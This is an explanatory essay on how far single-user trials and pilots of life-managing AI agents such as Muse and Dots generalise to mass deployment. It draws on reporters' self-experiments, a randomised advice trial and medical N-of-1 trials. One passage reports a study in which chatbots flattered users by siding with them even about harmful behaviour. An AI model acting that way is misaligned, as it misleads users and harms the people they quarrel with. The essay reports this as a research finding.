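# What small trials of life-managing AI can and cannot show about mass deployment

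## What a small trial measures and what mass deployment adds

A personal AI agent is software that acts for its user as well as answering questions. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and can use some of the user's accounts to do things like send emails and pay for flights. *Life-managing AI* is any AI system that makes or carries out a person's everyday decisions about schedule, purchases, messages, money or health habits. In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest technology companies began offering such systems to the general public. Most first-hand evidence about them comes from single users or small groups of volunteers. How far that evidence applies to a whole population is an open question, because a population also includes people who would never have volunteered and people who only live alongside users.

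### Muse and Dots

Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026, initially only for adults in the United States. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), it handles small jobs, such as an email or a travel booking, and longer ones, such as a yearlong exercise plan, and Meta says it can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for the user. Muse runs on a virtual machine (a sealed-off computer in a data centre) that also stores the user's data.

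Muse spread quickly. By 21 October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). More than a quarter of users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. The next most common use is connecting it to services such as email and calendar, and many people link it to their finances through Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. In the first week Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits.

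People who set up an agent do not necessarily use it. About 25% of those who have set up Muse use it on any given day. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) restates this as a quarter using it daily, which is a stronger claim, because the people who use it may differ from day to day. A few weeks after launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated seven-day retention at 30%, meaning that about seven in ten people who tried Muse were no longer using it a week later (EconoTimes, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*, 2026).

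OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its own agents on 29 September under the name Dots. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. It starts out with whatever ChatGPT already remembers about the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of a dot catching an unexpected rise in the internet bill, watching for apartments within a budget, or noticing that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starting a refund request once the user approves. Users write rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Both products need a lot of access to be useful. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*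 (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events.

The number of paying ChatGPT subscribers gives only a rough upper limit on how many people have a dot, since many subscribers will never have opened the feature. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December, out of about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

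How OpenAI released Dots matters more here than the count. For two months, only subscribers to the $100-a-month Pro plan could have one. Chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature used a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use it. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan. The company said that Pro users are "really eager early adopters", that it had worked with them to make Dots more reliable, and that it now had a product that could "scale to all the needs of our Plus user base" (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

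That is an inference from one group to another, and from few users to many. It may well be right, but OpenAI describes the first group as eager early adopters, which is also a reason to doubt that the second group will resemble it.

A *single-user trial* tests the system on one consenting person and looks only at the results for that person. A *pilot* tests it with a small group of consenting users before wide release. The Pro release of Dots was a pilot in a loose sense. *Population-wide alignment* is how well the system serves everyone affected once it is in wide use, counting rare harms, unequal results and effects on people who do not use it.

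### Aligned with whom?

People who work on AI safety call a system aligned when it does what people want it to do. This definition doesn't specify which people a life-managing AI should serve. An assistant is aligned under the own-user reading if it serves the person it works for. It is aligned under the everyone-affected reading only if its wide use serves everyone it affects, including people who don't use it.

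The own-user reading has much in its favor. Someone who hands over a mailbox and a bank login wants an agent on their side, and would be right to distrust one that quietly traded their interests against a stranger's. We accept that lawyers and accountants work for their clients while courts and tax authorities protect everyone else. The reading is also easier to apply, since a developer can ask users whether the assistant did what they wanted but cannot ask everyone affected. And a company that overrode its customers for what it saw as the common good would hold an alarming amount of power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relies on a similar idea when he names "individual empowerment as the source of prosperity" and attributes overall safety to a balance of power.

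The case for the everyone-affected reading starts from lawyers, whose loyalty to clients is tolerable because opposing counsel, judges and professional rules surround it, and because lawyers are expensive. An agent that files refund claims costs its user almost nothing per claim. Stores presumably set their price-match policies on the assumption that most customers never file claims. If every customer's agent files them, stores can be expected to tighten the policies, including for customers who have no agent. Sellers who have never installed anything are also affected if Muse passes over their shops. Meta is working with Walmart and the e-commerce company Shopify on a standard for users' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents, and Osmonbekov points out that this gives Meta more influence over which sellers a shopper finds at all.

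The everyone-affected reading has its own problem, because there is no natural limit on who counts as affected. Almost any useful product leaves somebody worse off, if only a competitor, so a strict version would rule out almost all of them. A workable version needs a rule for weighing gains against losses, and people disagree about that rule. The definition of population-wide alignment above doesn't settle the disagreement, but it does specify what has to be weighed.

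How much evidence is enough depends on what "aligned" means. If an assistant is aligned whenever it serves its own user, then only that user's outcome matters, and the user is already in the trial. A trial therefore settles the question for each user in it, and mass deployment looks like the same trial repeated many times. Developers' measurements fit this definition. LifeVal, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 to score its agents on everyday tasks, includes booking a class, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, all of which are errands for one person.

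But going from "serves its own user" to "small trials are enough" requires two further assumptions. People outside the trial must get roughly what people inside it got, and what each user gets must not depend on how many others use the AI. Neither follows from the own-user reading, and Meta rejects the second. It wants a large network quickly because it thinks "billions of Muses in a network at scale" will get more done by working together. Agents might also do worse together. In either case, a user's results would depend on other people's use, so even a firm believer in the own-user reading should want more than a small trial.

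### The gap as a sum of two terms

Y(a, s) stands for any outcome that matters to a person, such as hours of free time in a week. Here a is 1 if the person uses the system and 0 if not, and s is the share of other people who use it, from 0 to 1. Y(0,0) is then the outcome when nobody uses the system, as before it existed. Y(1,0) is the outcome when only this person uses it, Y(1,1) when everyone does, and Y(0,1) when everyone else does.

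The *individual effect*, Y(1,s) − Y(0,s), is the difference between one person's outcome with the system and without it. It depends on s, which people usually omit when they quote such an effect. The *average effect* is the mean of the individual effects over a stated group of people. The *full-deployment effect* is the average of Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) over everyone, which compares a world where everyone uses the system with one where nobody does.

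A good pilot estimates the volunteers' average of Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), because a few hundred users in a country of millions leave s at practically zero. It needs a comparison, such as a control group or alternating periods of use, because nobody can observe the same person in the same week both with and without the agent. Meta's published figures include no such comparison. The average purchase of over $200 describes what people do with Muse, but not how much of it they would have bought anyway.

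Someone deciding about mass deployment needs the full-deployment effect instead. To see how far apart the two quantities are, add and subtract Y(1,0) for each person:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

Now average both sides over everyone and subtract the pilot's result, the volunteers' average of Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). What remains is the gap:

Gap = {everyone's average of [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] − volunteers' average of [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]} + everyone's average of [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

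The part in curly brackets is the selection term. It is zero if volunteers gain as much from the system as people in general do. Otherwise it measures volunteer bias, the error that arises when people who agree to a trial differ from those the result is applied to. The rest is the scale term. It is zero if other people's use makes no difference to a user. Otherwise it measures interference, which is one person's use changing another person's outcome. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any outcome and any population. It is useful because it splits one vague worry into two questions that need quite different studies. For example, recruiting a more representative pilot group shrinks the selection term but does not change the scale term.

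In this invented example, a town has 100 people, 20 of whom would volunteer for a trial of a life-managing AI. The volunteers are busy and good with software. As the town's only user, each volunteer would gain 5 hours of free time a week, and each of the other 80 people would gain 1 hour. When everyone has an agent, the agents compete for the same appointments and clog the same helplines, so each user is 2 hours a week worse off than they would be as the only user. If just one person has no agent, that person waits behind everyone else and loses 3 hours a week.

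| Change in weekly free hours, against a town with no agents (invented numbers) | 20 volunteers | 80 others | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only user in town: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | +5 | +1 | +1.8 |
| User, and everyone else uses it too: Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | +3 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Non-user, and everyone else uses it: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The measured gain in the pilot is 5 hours, while the effect of full deployment is a loss of 0.2 hours. The selection term accounts for −3.2 hours (1.8 − 5) of the −5.2-hour difference, and the scale term accounts for the other −2 hours.

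The result in the bottom row is worse. Suppose the whole town has adopted the agents and a researcher tests them on every resident, one at a time, by taking that person's agent away for a while. The volunteers drop from +3 to −3, so their agents appear to be worth 6 hours a week. The others drop from −1 to −3, so theirs appear to be worth 2. Every single-user trial comes out positive and every resident is right to keep the agent, yet the town as a whole has slightly less free time than before anyone had one. No number of single-user trials would reveal this, because each of them holds s fixed.

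Neither term has to be negative. People who struggle with forms and phone menus might gain the most from an agent and be the least likely to sign up for a trial, in which case the pilot understates the benefit. If Meta is right about networks, the scale term is positive as well. Changing the invented town's scale term from −2 to +1 makes the full-deployment effect a gain of 2.8 hours.

Representing everyone else's behaviour by a single number, s, is a simplification because it ignores who the other users are. It matters to a tenant whether the agents in town belong to rival tenants or to landlords. Considering only full deployment is also a simplification, because for the foreseeable future some people will use agents and others will not. In that case, the overall result combines the users' change, Y(1,s) − Y(0,0), with the non-users' change, Y(0,s) − Y(0,0), and a trial that enrols only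 users does not measure the non-users' change.

Real products are still close to the pilot end of the scale. Meta expects to serve billions of people, but Muse's ten million set-ups equal less than 3% of the population of the US and Canada, and the share active on a given day is under 1%. In some offices and circles of friends, s will already be much higher. But for the two countries as a whole, Muse's first six weeks are evidence about Y(1,s) with s near zero, from people who chose to install it.

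### Two things an average can hide

Even a perfect estimate of the full-deployment effect would leave some things out, because it is an average taken at one moment.

Rare, severe harm barely changes an average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent saves its typical user $20 a month but each month makes a $50,000 mistake for one user in 100,000. The mistakes would lower the average monthly saving by 50 cents. With 10 million users, they would also ruin 100 people's finances every month. A pilot with a few hundred participants would most likely end without a single case.

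Y(a, s) also leaves out change over time. People alter their habits around a tool, and companies alter the tool. Dots ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model when Pro subscribers first got them. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing tasks to models that need less computing power, and later that month it released two newer models. The agents that Plus subscribers received in December were therefore not quite the same as those Pro subscribers had tried in September.

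Users also self-select over time, by staying or leaving. Meta says retention among its earliest adopters seems to improve the longer they use Muse. People may be finding it more useful as it learns about them, or dissatisfied users may have left early, and the retention curve would look much the same in both cases. Meta also plans to start charging businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Purchases from September and October 2026 cannot show whether such fees will affect which shop the agent picks.

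## Reporters who let AI run their lives for a week or a year

In 2024 the journalist Kashmir Hill let generative AI make nearly 100 decisions for her in one week and wrote about it for The New York Times. She used two dozen tools, mostly chatbots. ChatGPT planned the family's meals and wrote the shopping list, a styling app judged her wardrobe from photographs, and other software cloned her voice and built a video avatar of her. She called the experiment "admittedly ridiculous" but wanted to see what the technology might do for harried parents.

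The tools saved her time, relieved her of constant decisions and made no terrible mistakes. She had wanted to repaint her home office for more than a year but couldn't choose a colour. ChatGPT picked one from five stripes on the wall, though it got the name of the paint wrong. It also recommended a textured bob, which people complimented. She was still happy to take back control when the week ended.

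The AI's messages to her family went worse. AI wrote her husband a loving text saying he could go golfing, and he knew immediately that she hadn't written it. Her mother received an affectionate message from the avatar, found it phony and thought her daughter was angry with her. Her mother-in-law was delighted by a message saying she was welcome to visit, until it occurred to her that AI might have written it.

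Joanna Stern, then a technology columnist at The Wall Street Journal, spent all of 2025 bringing AI gadgets, services and agents into her work and family life. Her book about it, *I Am Not a Robot*, came out in May 2026. In McKinsey's *Testing AI's limits in a one-year experiment*, an interview about the book, she describes a bracelet that transcribed her days and reminded her of things she had said she would do. The laundry robot she found could fold only T-shirts, and slowly. She also limited what she let AI do, and says she would have been divorced and lost her job if it had answered every text and email. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Year With AI* (2026), an account of a talk she gave that May, she concluded that people should handle personal communication themselves because automated replies feel generic.

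### Reviewers try Muse and Dots

Hill's chatbots mostly gave advice, and she did the shopping and painting herself, but the agents that reporters tested in the autumn of 2026 could carry out tasks themselves. In *I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent*, written for The New York Times, Tan (2026) describes using the agent, Muse, nonstop for two weeks with bank accounts and email connected. Muse ordered groceries, scheduled meetings and set fantasy football line-ups. It also phoned Tan's dental insurer, gave a member ID, answered a security question, waited on hold and connected Tan to the representative. Tan had never found an AI app more useful.

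Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, had already begun to warm to AI before the trial and found Muse "genuinely exciting". In November, for *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, Radochia (2026) had both agents search eBay for old technology, scan email and plan a drive to Florida, and they did about equally well. Radochia chose to stay with Muse for the time being, but wouldn't quite trust it to complete the hotel bookings.

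Other tests were narrower. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes how Muse found an important email he had missed, drafted a reply, edited it with him and sent it. He concluded from experiences like this that personal agents will probably change the world. The tester in TechRadar's *I challenged Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000* checked a claim by Meta's chief AI officer that Muse can save its user that much, and saved $35. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) was using a dot more and more after a few days, and complained mainly that it could connect to only one Mac at a time and that each user gets only one dot.

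### What these trials leave out

None of these accounts compares a stretch of life with AI to a similar stretch without it. That hardly matters for Tan's call to an insurer, because waiting on hold is familiar enough that Tan can say with some confidence that Muse made the call easier. It matters more for the office wall. Judith Donath, who studies people's relationship with technology at Harvard, told Hill that using AI wasn't much better than flipping a coin, but a coin would also have ended a year of indecision. To find out whether ChatGPT's judgement helped, or only the relief of letting something else decide, Hill would have needed a second week in which a coin made the choices. The compliments on the haircut are weak evidence for the same reason, since people tend to compliment any new haircut.

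An ordinary week beforehand would be a poor comparison too, because weeks differ. When doctors run N-of-1 trials on single patients, they usually alternate treatment and comparison periods in random order, so that a quiet week or a sick child is equally likely to fall in either. Radochia's second test comes closest to a controlled comparison, since both agents had the same tasks. But it compares the agents only with each other, and Muse came first, so habits formed with Muse may have affected the judgement of the dot. Radochia also says the cost of the Pro plan "absolutely skews my view", and eighteen days after the review appeared, a dot no longer required that plan.

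The testers also chose the tasks. A collector of vintage technology asks for eBay bargains, and a writer for an Apple site wants to control several Macs. Both are sensible tests, but someone fighting an eviction would learn little from them. Hill also told the chatbots she was a journalist conducting an experiment, which may have changed their answers. Anthropic's chatbot Claude replied that making decisions for her was a bad idea. A parent who only asked what to cook would probably not have received that warning.

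The length of these trials also limits what they can show. Most people who try Muse seem to have given up by about the time a one-week review ends. Stern told McKinsey that she was "constantly chasing what was next" during her year, so new products kept arriving and few of them can have had the full year's trial that ought to be long enough for novelty to fade.

She had also sold the book before the year began, so she had to get one out of the experiment. Newspapers have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because an editor has little use for a story about a week when the agent was slightly useful. Readers therefore probably see "blown away" and "just $35" more often than the middling results that many users may be getting.

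A clean record over a week is weak evidence of safety. If each decision carries an independent chance *p* of a terrible mistake, the chance of making 100 decisions without one is (1 − *p*)^100, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3%. So Hill's week is compatible with a rate of three terrible mistakes per 100 decisions, or about three a week at her pace. She was also paying close attention, and refused when the styling app suggested a fluorescent exercise shirt under a black blazer. Stern vetoed suggestions as well, and Radochia kept control of the bookings. All three tested AI under the supervision of an alert professional who could say no, whereas many people will want an agent so that they can stop paying attention.

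### What one user can establish

A single trial can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. One successful call shows that an agent can get through an insurer's phone system, and one mother's horrified reaction shows that a message meant kindly can hurt. The $35 test doesn't contradict the claim that Muse *can* save someone $1,000, since another user might save that much. It contradicts only the claim that every user will, which is how a hopeful customer may well understand the first claim.

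First-person accounts are also good at describing what delegation feels like. Voorhees noticed that the dot asked for access gradually, as tasks required it, and that this made it comfortable to allow more. Desai (2026), in *My AI agent is making me lamer*, reports having an almost empty inbox and a better-run life, but also feeling less interesting than ever. The saved time was supposed to go to things Desai loves, but it went to asking the agent about discounts at ten in the evening.

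Details like these help researchers decide what to measure. A study that counted only hours saved would record Desai as a success, so researchers should also ask what people do with those hours. Voorhees's experience suggests checking how much access users have granted after a month, and whether they remember granting it. Radochia spent a few dollars on Muse's eBay finds and wasn't sure this was a good thing, which is a reason to compare people's total spending with and without an agent. Hill's week suggests surveying users' mothers-in-law, which few researchers would otherwise think to do.

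### People who never signed up

Hill agreed to her own experiment, but her relatives hadn't agreed to receive AI-written messages. Her relatives are examples of the non-users whose change in outcome is Y(0,s) − Y(0,0). Hill found out how they felt because they told her. A clerk who takes a call from Muse probably won't tell the user how they felt about it, and the user will count the errand as done.

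Stern's bracelet raises a similar problem because its transcripts contain other people's words as well as hers, and she could consent only for herself. In late 2025, Amazon bought the company that made the bracelet, and Stern told McKinsey that Amazon now has access to all that information about her life. Neither she nor the people she had talked to could have agreed to that when she started wearing it.

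Sometimes the user is pleased because someone else loses out. Stanford computer scientists found that chatbots advising on personal conflicts tended to take the user's side, even when the user described harmful or illegal behaviour. Users became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, and they still preferred the agreeable AI (Stanford, 2026). If these users had kept diaries, they would have recorded the advice as good, though the people they had quarrelled with might have disagreed.

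### Average advice

Hill thought the tools were turning her into a "Basic B", someone with conventional tastes. The chatbots' top suggestion for her office was taupe. When she showed colleagues an outfit the styling app had approved, one said she looked as if she had bought the clothes off the mannequin. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, told her that language models tend to give "the average of what everyone wants".

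If that is right, AI may be steering everyone towards the same choices. One user can suspect this but cannot test it, because that requires comparing different people's choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose equally often among ten paint colours when they decide for themselves, but with AI, 60% choose one favoured colour and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. A user paints her office sage without knowing which colour the AI favours. Without steering, the chance of sage was 10%. With steering, there is a one-in-ten chance that sage is the favourite, which contributes 6%, and a nine-in-ten chance that it isn't, which contributes 4%. The total is again 10%, so she cannot use her own choice to judge whether the AI is steering people. Two users could get some evidence by comparing colours, which would match 10% of the time without steering and about 38% of the time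 with it.

AI also suggested a bob to Stern, who refused it. Two bobs are at best a hint that AI gives users similar advice, since the cut is common and a human stylist might have suggested it to both women. A proper test needs many users and a record of what similar people choose without AI. A lone tester could do part of this by asking a chatbot the same question hundreds of times under different invented identities. That would measure how varied the answers are, but not how people respond to them, which can differ even when the suggestion is the same, as it did with Hill and Stern.

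The advice may also have been bland simply because Hill told the chatbots little about herself beyond her job and her family. Muse and Dots, which can read a user's mail, might do better, although the styling app had images of Hill's face and wardrobe and still suggested the mannequin outfit. Sameness is harmless when many people paint their offices sage, but it causes crowding when agents all pick the same road or restaurant.

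### A trial with a control group

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different kind of experiment. The lead researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 they recruited a group of 2,302 adults that broadly matched the UK census. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular chatbot models at the time.

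Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups. Eight groups received personal advice, each under a different combination of three settings: extra or minimal safety instructions, specific or general advice, and access or no access to the participant's personal information. The ninth, a control group, chatted about their hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

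Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had only discussed hobbies with the chatbot. The difference is about 16 percentage points, a smaller effect than the first figure alone suggests. Giving the model personal information raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes more than 60% of the time.

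People who followed the chatbot's advice about a personal problem felt better for it than people who didn't, by about one point on a five-point scale, but the pattern was just as strong among people in the control group who followed suggestions about hobbies. A diarist in the study could have truthfully written that she took the advice and now feels better, but she would have had no control group to compare herself with. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion lifts the mood, or perhaps people who are ready for a change are more likely both to follow advice and to improve. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, and at the follow-up Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in well-being between the two groups.

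The same goes for harm. Roughly 6–8% of participants in each group, including the one that had talked about hobbies, got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety. Any of those who got worse could have written a sincere and alarming article about what a chatbot did to them.

The control group in this trial also talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot compare AI with no AI. The experiment in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) does make that comparison. People who talked to a chatbot were happier right afterwards than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. This is compatible with the British result, which is about how people felt weeks later.

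A control group can also separate the effect of what an agent knows about its user from the effect of the user growing familiar with it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot was randomly given summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile drawn from a survey, or no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. A Muse user who feels closer to the agent after a week may attribute this to what it has learned about them, but a chatbot with no memory might have had much the same effect.

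The British trial also has gaps. Participants reported their own behaviour after a single short chat, and a filter replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one harmful reply. All of them came from a website where people sign up for paid studies, so matching the sample to the census doesn't remove volunteer bias. GPT-4o could only give advice, whereas Muse can also send emails. The researchers questioned only the people who received the advice, not the partners or employers their later actions may have affected.

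## N-of-1 trials in medicine and the statin experiment

Doctors faced the reporters' problem long before AI agents existed. A patient who feels better after a month on a new drug may have improved because of the drug, because the illness eased by itself, or because they expected to feel better. In an N-of-1 trial, the patient switches between the treatment and a comparison several times and records the same outcome throughout. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) traces the method's use in clinical medicine to a 1986 trial in a patient with severe asthma.

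### How the method works

A single switch from one treatment to another proves little, because something else may have changed in the same week. Repetition makes such coincidences less likely. If a patient's pain falls each of the four times she starts a drug and returns each time she stops, a spell of warm weather won't explain it. Random order matters because patients who choose when to start and stop tend to choose according to how they feel.

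Carryover occurs when a treatment's effect outlasts the treatment, which makes the next period look more like the last one than it should. A washout is a gap that lets the old effect fade before the new period begins. If a gap would be unsafe or make the trial too long, researchers can instead ignore the first measurements after each switch. Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, call this an analytic washout and warn that it depends on an untestable assumption about how long the old effect lasts.

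Blinding means hiding from the patient, and usually from the doctor, which treatment the patient is taking. Drug researchers do this with a placebo, a tablet that looks like the drug but has no active ingredient.

Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, calls the quantity that such a trial estimates the *average period treatment effect*, or APTE. In each period t the patient would have one outcome with the treatment, Yₜ(1), and another without it, Yₜ(0), and researchers see only one of the two. Over m periods, the average is

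APTE = (1/m) × {[Y₁(1) − Y₁(0)] + … + [Yₘ(1) − Yₘ(0)]}

Because the treated periods are chosen at random, the patient's mean outcome in treated periods minus the mean in untreated periods is a fair estimate of the APTE, as long as no effects carry over from one period to the next.

An ordinary drug trial averages results across patients. If a drug lowered half of all patients' pain by two points and raised the other half's by two points, the average effect would be zero, and researchers running a conventional trial would conclude that the drug does nothing. In a series of N-of-1 trials, each patient would learn how the drug affects their own pain, but one patient's result would not predict another's.

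### A small example: sleep and blood sugar

*Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Blood Glucose, Food Cravings, and Affect* (Daza, Wac and Oppezzo, 2019) tested whether a short night's sleep raises blood sugar the next day. Daza and Wac were the participants, but Daza's equipment failed after a week, so the results come only from Wac. She was a healthy 39-year-old who slept well.

Her trial had eight periods of three days. Four began with a night of at most four hours' sleep, followed by two recovery nights as a washout. In the other four, she slept at least six hours every night. The periods came in pairs, one of each kind, in random order. She learned the order only as each pair began, which kept her from sleeping extra well ahead of a short night. A sensor measured her blood sugar about every 15 minutes and produced 845 usable readings for the days included in the analysis.

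The first analysis suggested that short nights lowered her blood sugar by about 9%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The p-value was 0.0063, meaning that if sleep made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than once in 150 trials. The researchers then checked whether the readings were independent of each other after accounting for sleep and period, as that figure assumed. The readings were strongly correlated, because blood sugar usually changes little in 15 minutes. When the researchers added the two preceding readings to the model, the apparent effect of sleep disappeared (p = 0.66).

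The 845 readings made the evidence look much stronger than it was, because Wac had only four short nights to compare with four normal ones. Four pairs, each in one of two orders, allow only 16 possible schedules, so an analysis based only on the random order could not have produced a p-value below 1 in 16, or about 0.06.

The revised model doesn't show that short nights are harmless either. Schmid and Yang point out that once a model includes the previous measurement, the treatment effect compares moments with the same previous measurement. If a short night lowers blood sugar all day, the reading 15 minutes ago is already low, and the model attributes most of the drop to that reading. With the coefficients that Daza and colleagues report, a steady 9% drop would appear as a sleep effect of less than 1%. Eight days of data from one woman were too few to establish whether short nights affected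 her blood sugar.

The same problem would affect anyone who uses a smartwatch or a screen-time log to test an AI agent. These devices record thousands of data points, but the amount of evidence depends mainly on how many times the agent is switched on and off.

### The SAMSON trial

Statins lower cholesterol and so prevent heart attacks and strokes. Most people who start taking them give them up, usually because of side effects such as aching muscles. Yet in placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants, people on statins had no more symptoms than people on placebo. Doctors therefore had patients who were sure the tablets made them ill, even though the trial evidence seemed to show otherwise.

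*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports on SAMSON (Self-Assessment Method for Statin Side-effects Or Nocebo), an experiment on 60 such patients. In a nocebo effect, people feel worse because they expect to. Each participant received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year. Four contained a statin (20 mg of atorvastatin), four contained identical-looking placebo tablets and four were empty. A statistician put the bottles in random order, and neither the participants nor the other staff knew which tablets were which. Every day the participants scored their symptoms on a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). If a month became intolerable, they could stop its tablets early and start the next bottle on schedule. Forty-nine participants completed the year.

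| Type of month | Mean symptom score (95% confidence interval) | Months stopped early because of symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 (4.7–11.3) | – |
| Placebo | 15.4 (12.1–18.7) | 38 of 221 |
| Statin | 16.3 (13.0–19.6) | 46 of 213 |

The participants were right that the tablets made them feel worse. Their symptom scores were about twice as high in statin months as in months without tablets, but placebo tablets made them feel almost as bad. The nocebo ratio is the extra symptoms on placebo divided by the extra symptoms on the statin, or 7.4 ÷ 8.3, which is about 0.9. So about 90% of the symptoms that came with taking a statin also came with taking an inactive tablet.

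The empty bottles made this calculation possible. Without them, equal scores in statin and placebo months could have meant that the participants had aches all the time. Some did, including one who had strong symptoms all year whatever was in the bottle. Another had almost none, and a third felt worse on both kinds of tablet. In a later article, *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) identify one participant who may have had a true reaction to the drug, which an average over 60 people would hide.

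The researchers had planned to calculate the ratio for each participant and then average the ratios. But someone who scores 5 without tablets, 10 on placebo and 5.1 on a statin has a ratio of 50, and someone who feels better on statins than without them can have a negative one. The average was 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide to be useful. On an independent statistician's advice, the researchers instead pooled everyone's scores before calculating the ratio, which gave the figure of 0.9. They disclosed the change in full.

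SAMSON also explains why patients had been so sure that statins caused their symptoms. Many had already tested this themselves by stopping the tablets when they felt awful and restarting when they felt well. Because symptoms fluctuate, these patients would probably have improved after stopping and worsened after restarting even if the drug had no effect. Each round therefore makes the patient more confident that the drug is to blame, whether or not it is. Quick relief after stopping doesn't prove that the drug was the cause either, since symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when participants stopped a statin and 60% of the occasions when they stopped a placebo.

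After the year, each participant reviewed their results with a doctor and a nurse. Six months later, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again. That is a high number for people who hadn't intended to restart when they entered the trial, but there was no comparison group. Some might have restarted anyway, since doctors routinely suggest another attempt, and 12 of the participants had already tried at least four different statins or doses.

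The trial accepted only people who had given up statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting, since slower symptoms would not have had time to appear in a one-month period. Fifty of the 60 participants were over 60, and 54 were white. All were willing to score their symptoms every day for a year. The result therefore applies to people who react quickly and badly to statin tablets, on one drug at one dose. Howard and colleagues say the trial's main limitation is that it doesn't cover people whose symptoms start later, such as someone whose muscles begin to ache after six months.

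### Pooling trials of single people

When many people run similar N-of-1 trials, researchers can analyse the trials together in a hierarchical model, which has two levels. At the lower level, each person's measured effect is their true effect plus noise. At the upper level, the true effects of different people vary around a group mean. Fitting both levels at once gives an estimate of the mean, an estimate of how widely people differ, and a better estimate for each individual. Schmid and Yang describe the individual estimate as a mixture of the person's own result and the group's, weighted by how precise each is:

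Individual estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group mean, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + v)

Here v is the variance of the noise in the person's own result, and τ² is the variance of true effects between people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users of an AI meal planner save 2 hours a week on average, and that true savings vary across users with a standard deviation of 1 hour, so τ² = 1. One user's trial shows savings of 6 hours, but her savings varied a lot from week to week, and the standard error of her result is 2 hours, so v = 4. Then w = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and her estimate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 hours, which is much closer to the group average than to her own result. If she ran the trial for roughly sixteen times as many weeks, her standard error would fall to half an hour, w would rise to 0.8, and the estimate would be 5.2 hours.

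Other people's data can overrule a patient's own experience because the most impressive results in any batch of noisy trials are usually the ones that luck has helped. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of 200 N-of-1 trials that ran at about the same time as SAMSON. Each participant was due to have three two-month periods on a statin and three on placebo, and scored muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 only in the last week of each period, to avoid carryover. The pooled difference between statin and placebo was −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.14. Yet 17 of the 113 people who finished and received their results had scored at least one point worse on the statin, and the researchers told them that it might be contributing to their symptoms. That was probably true for some of them, but others probably had worse scores by chance.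 Shrinking all 17 results towards the group mean, which was near zero, allows for the effect of chance.

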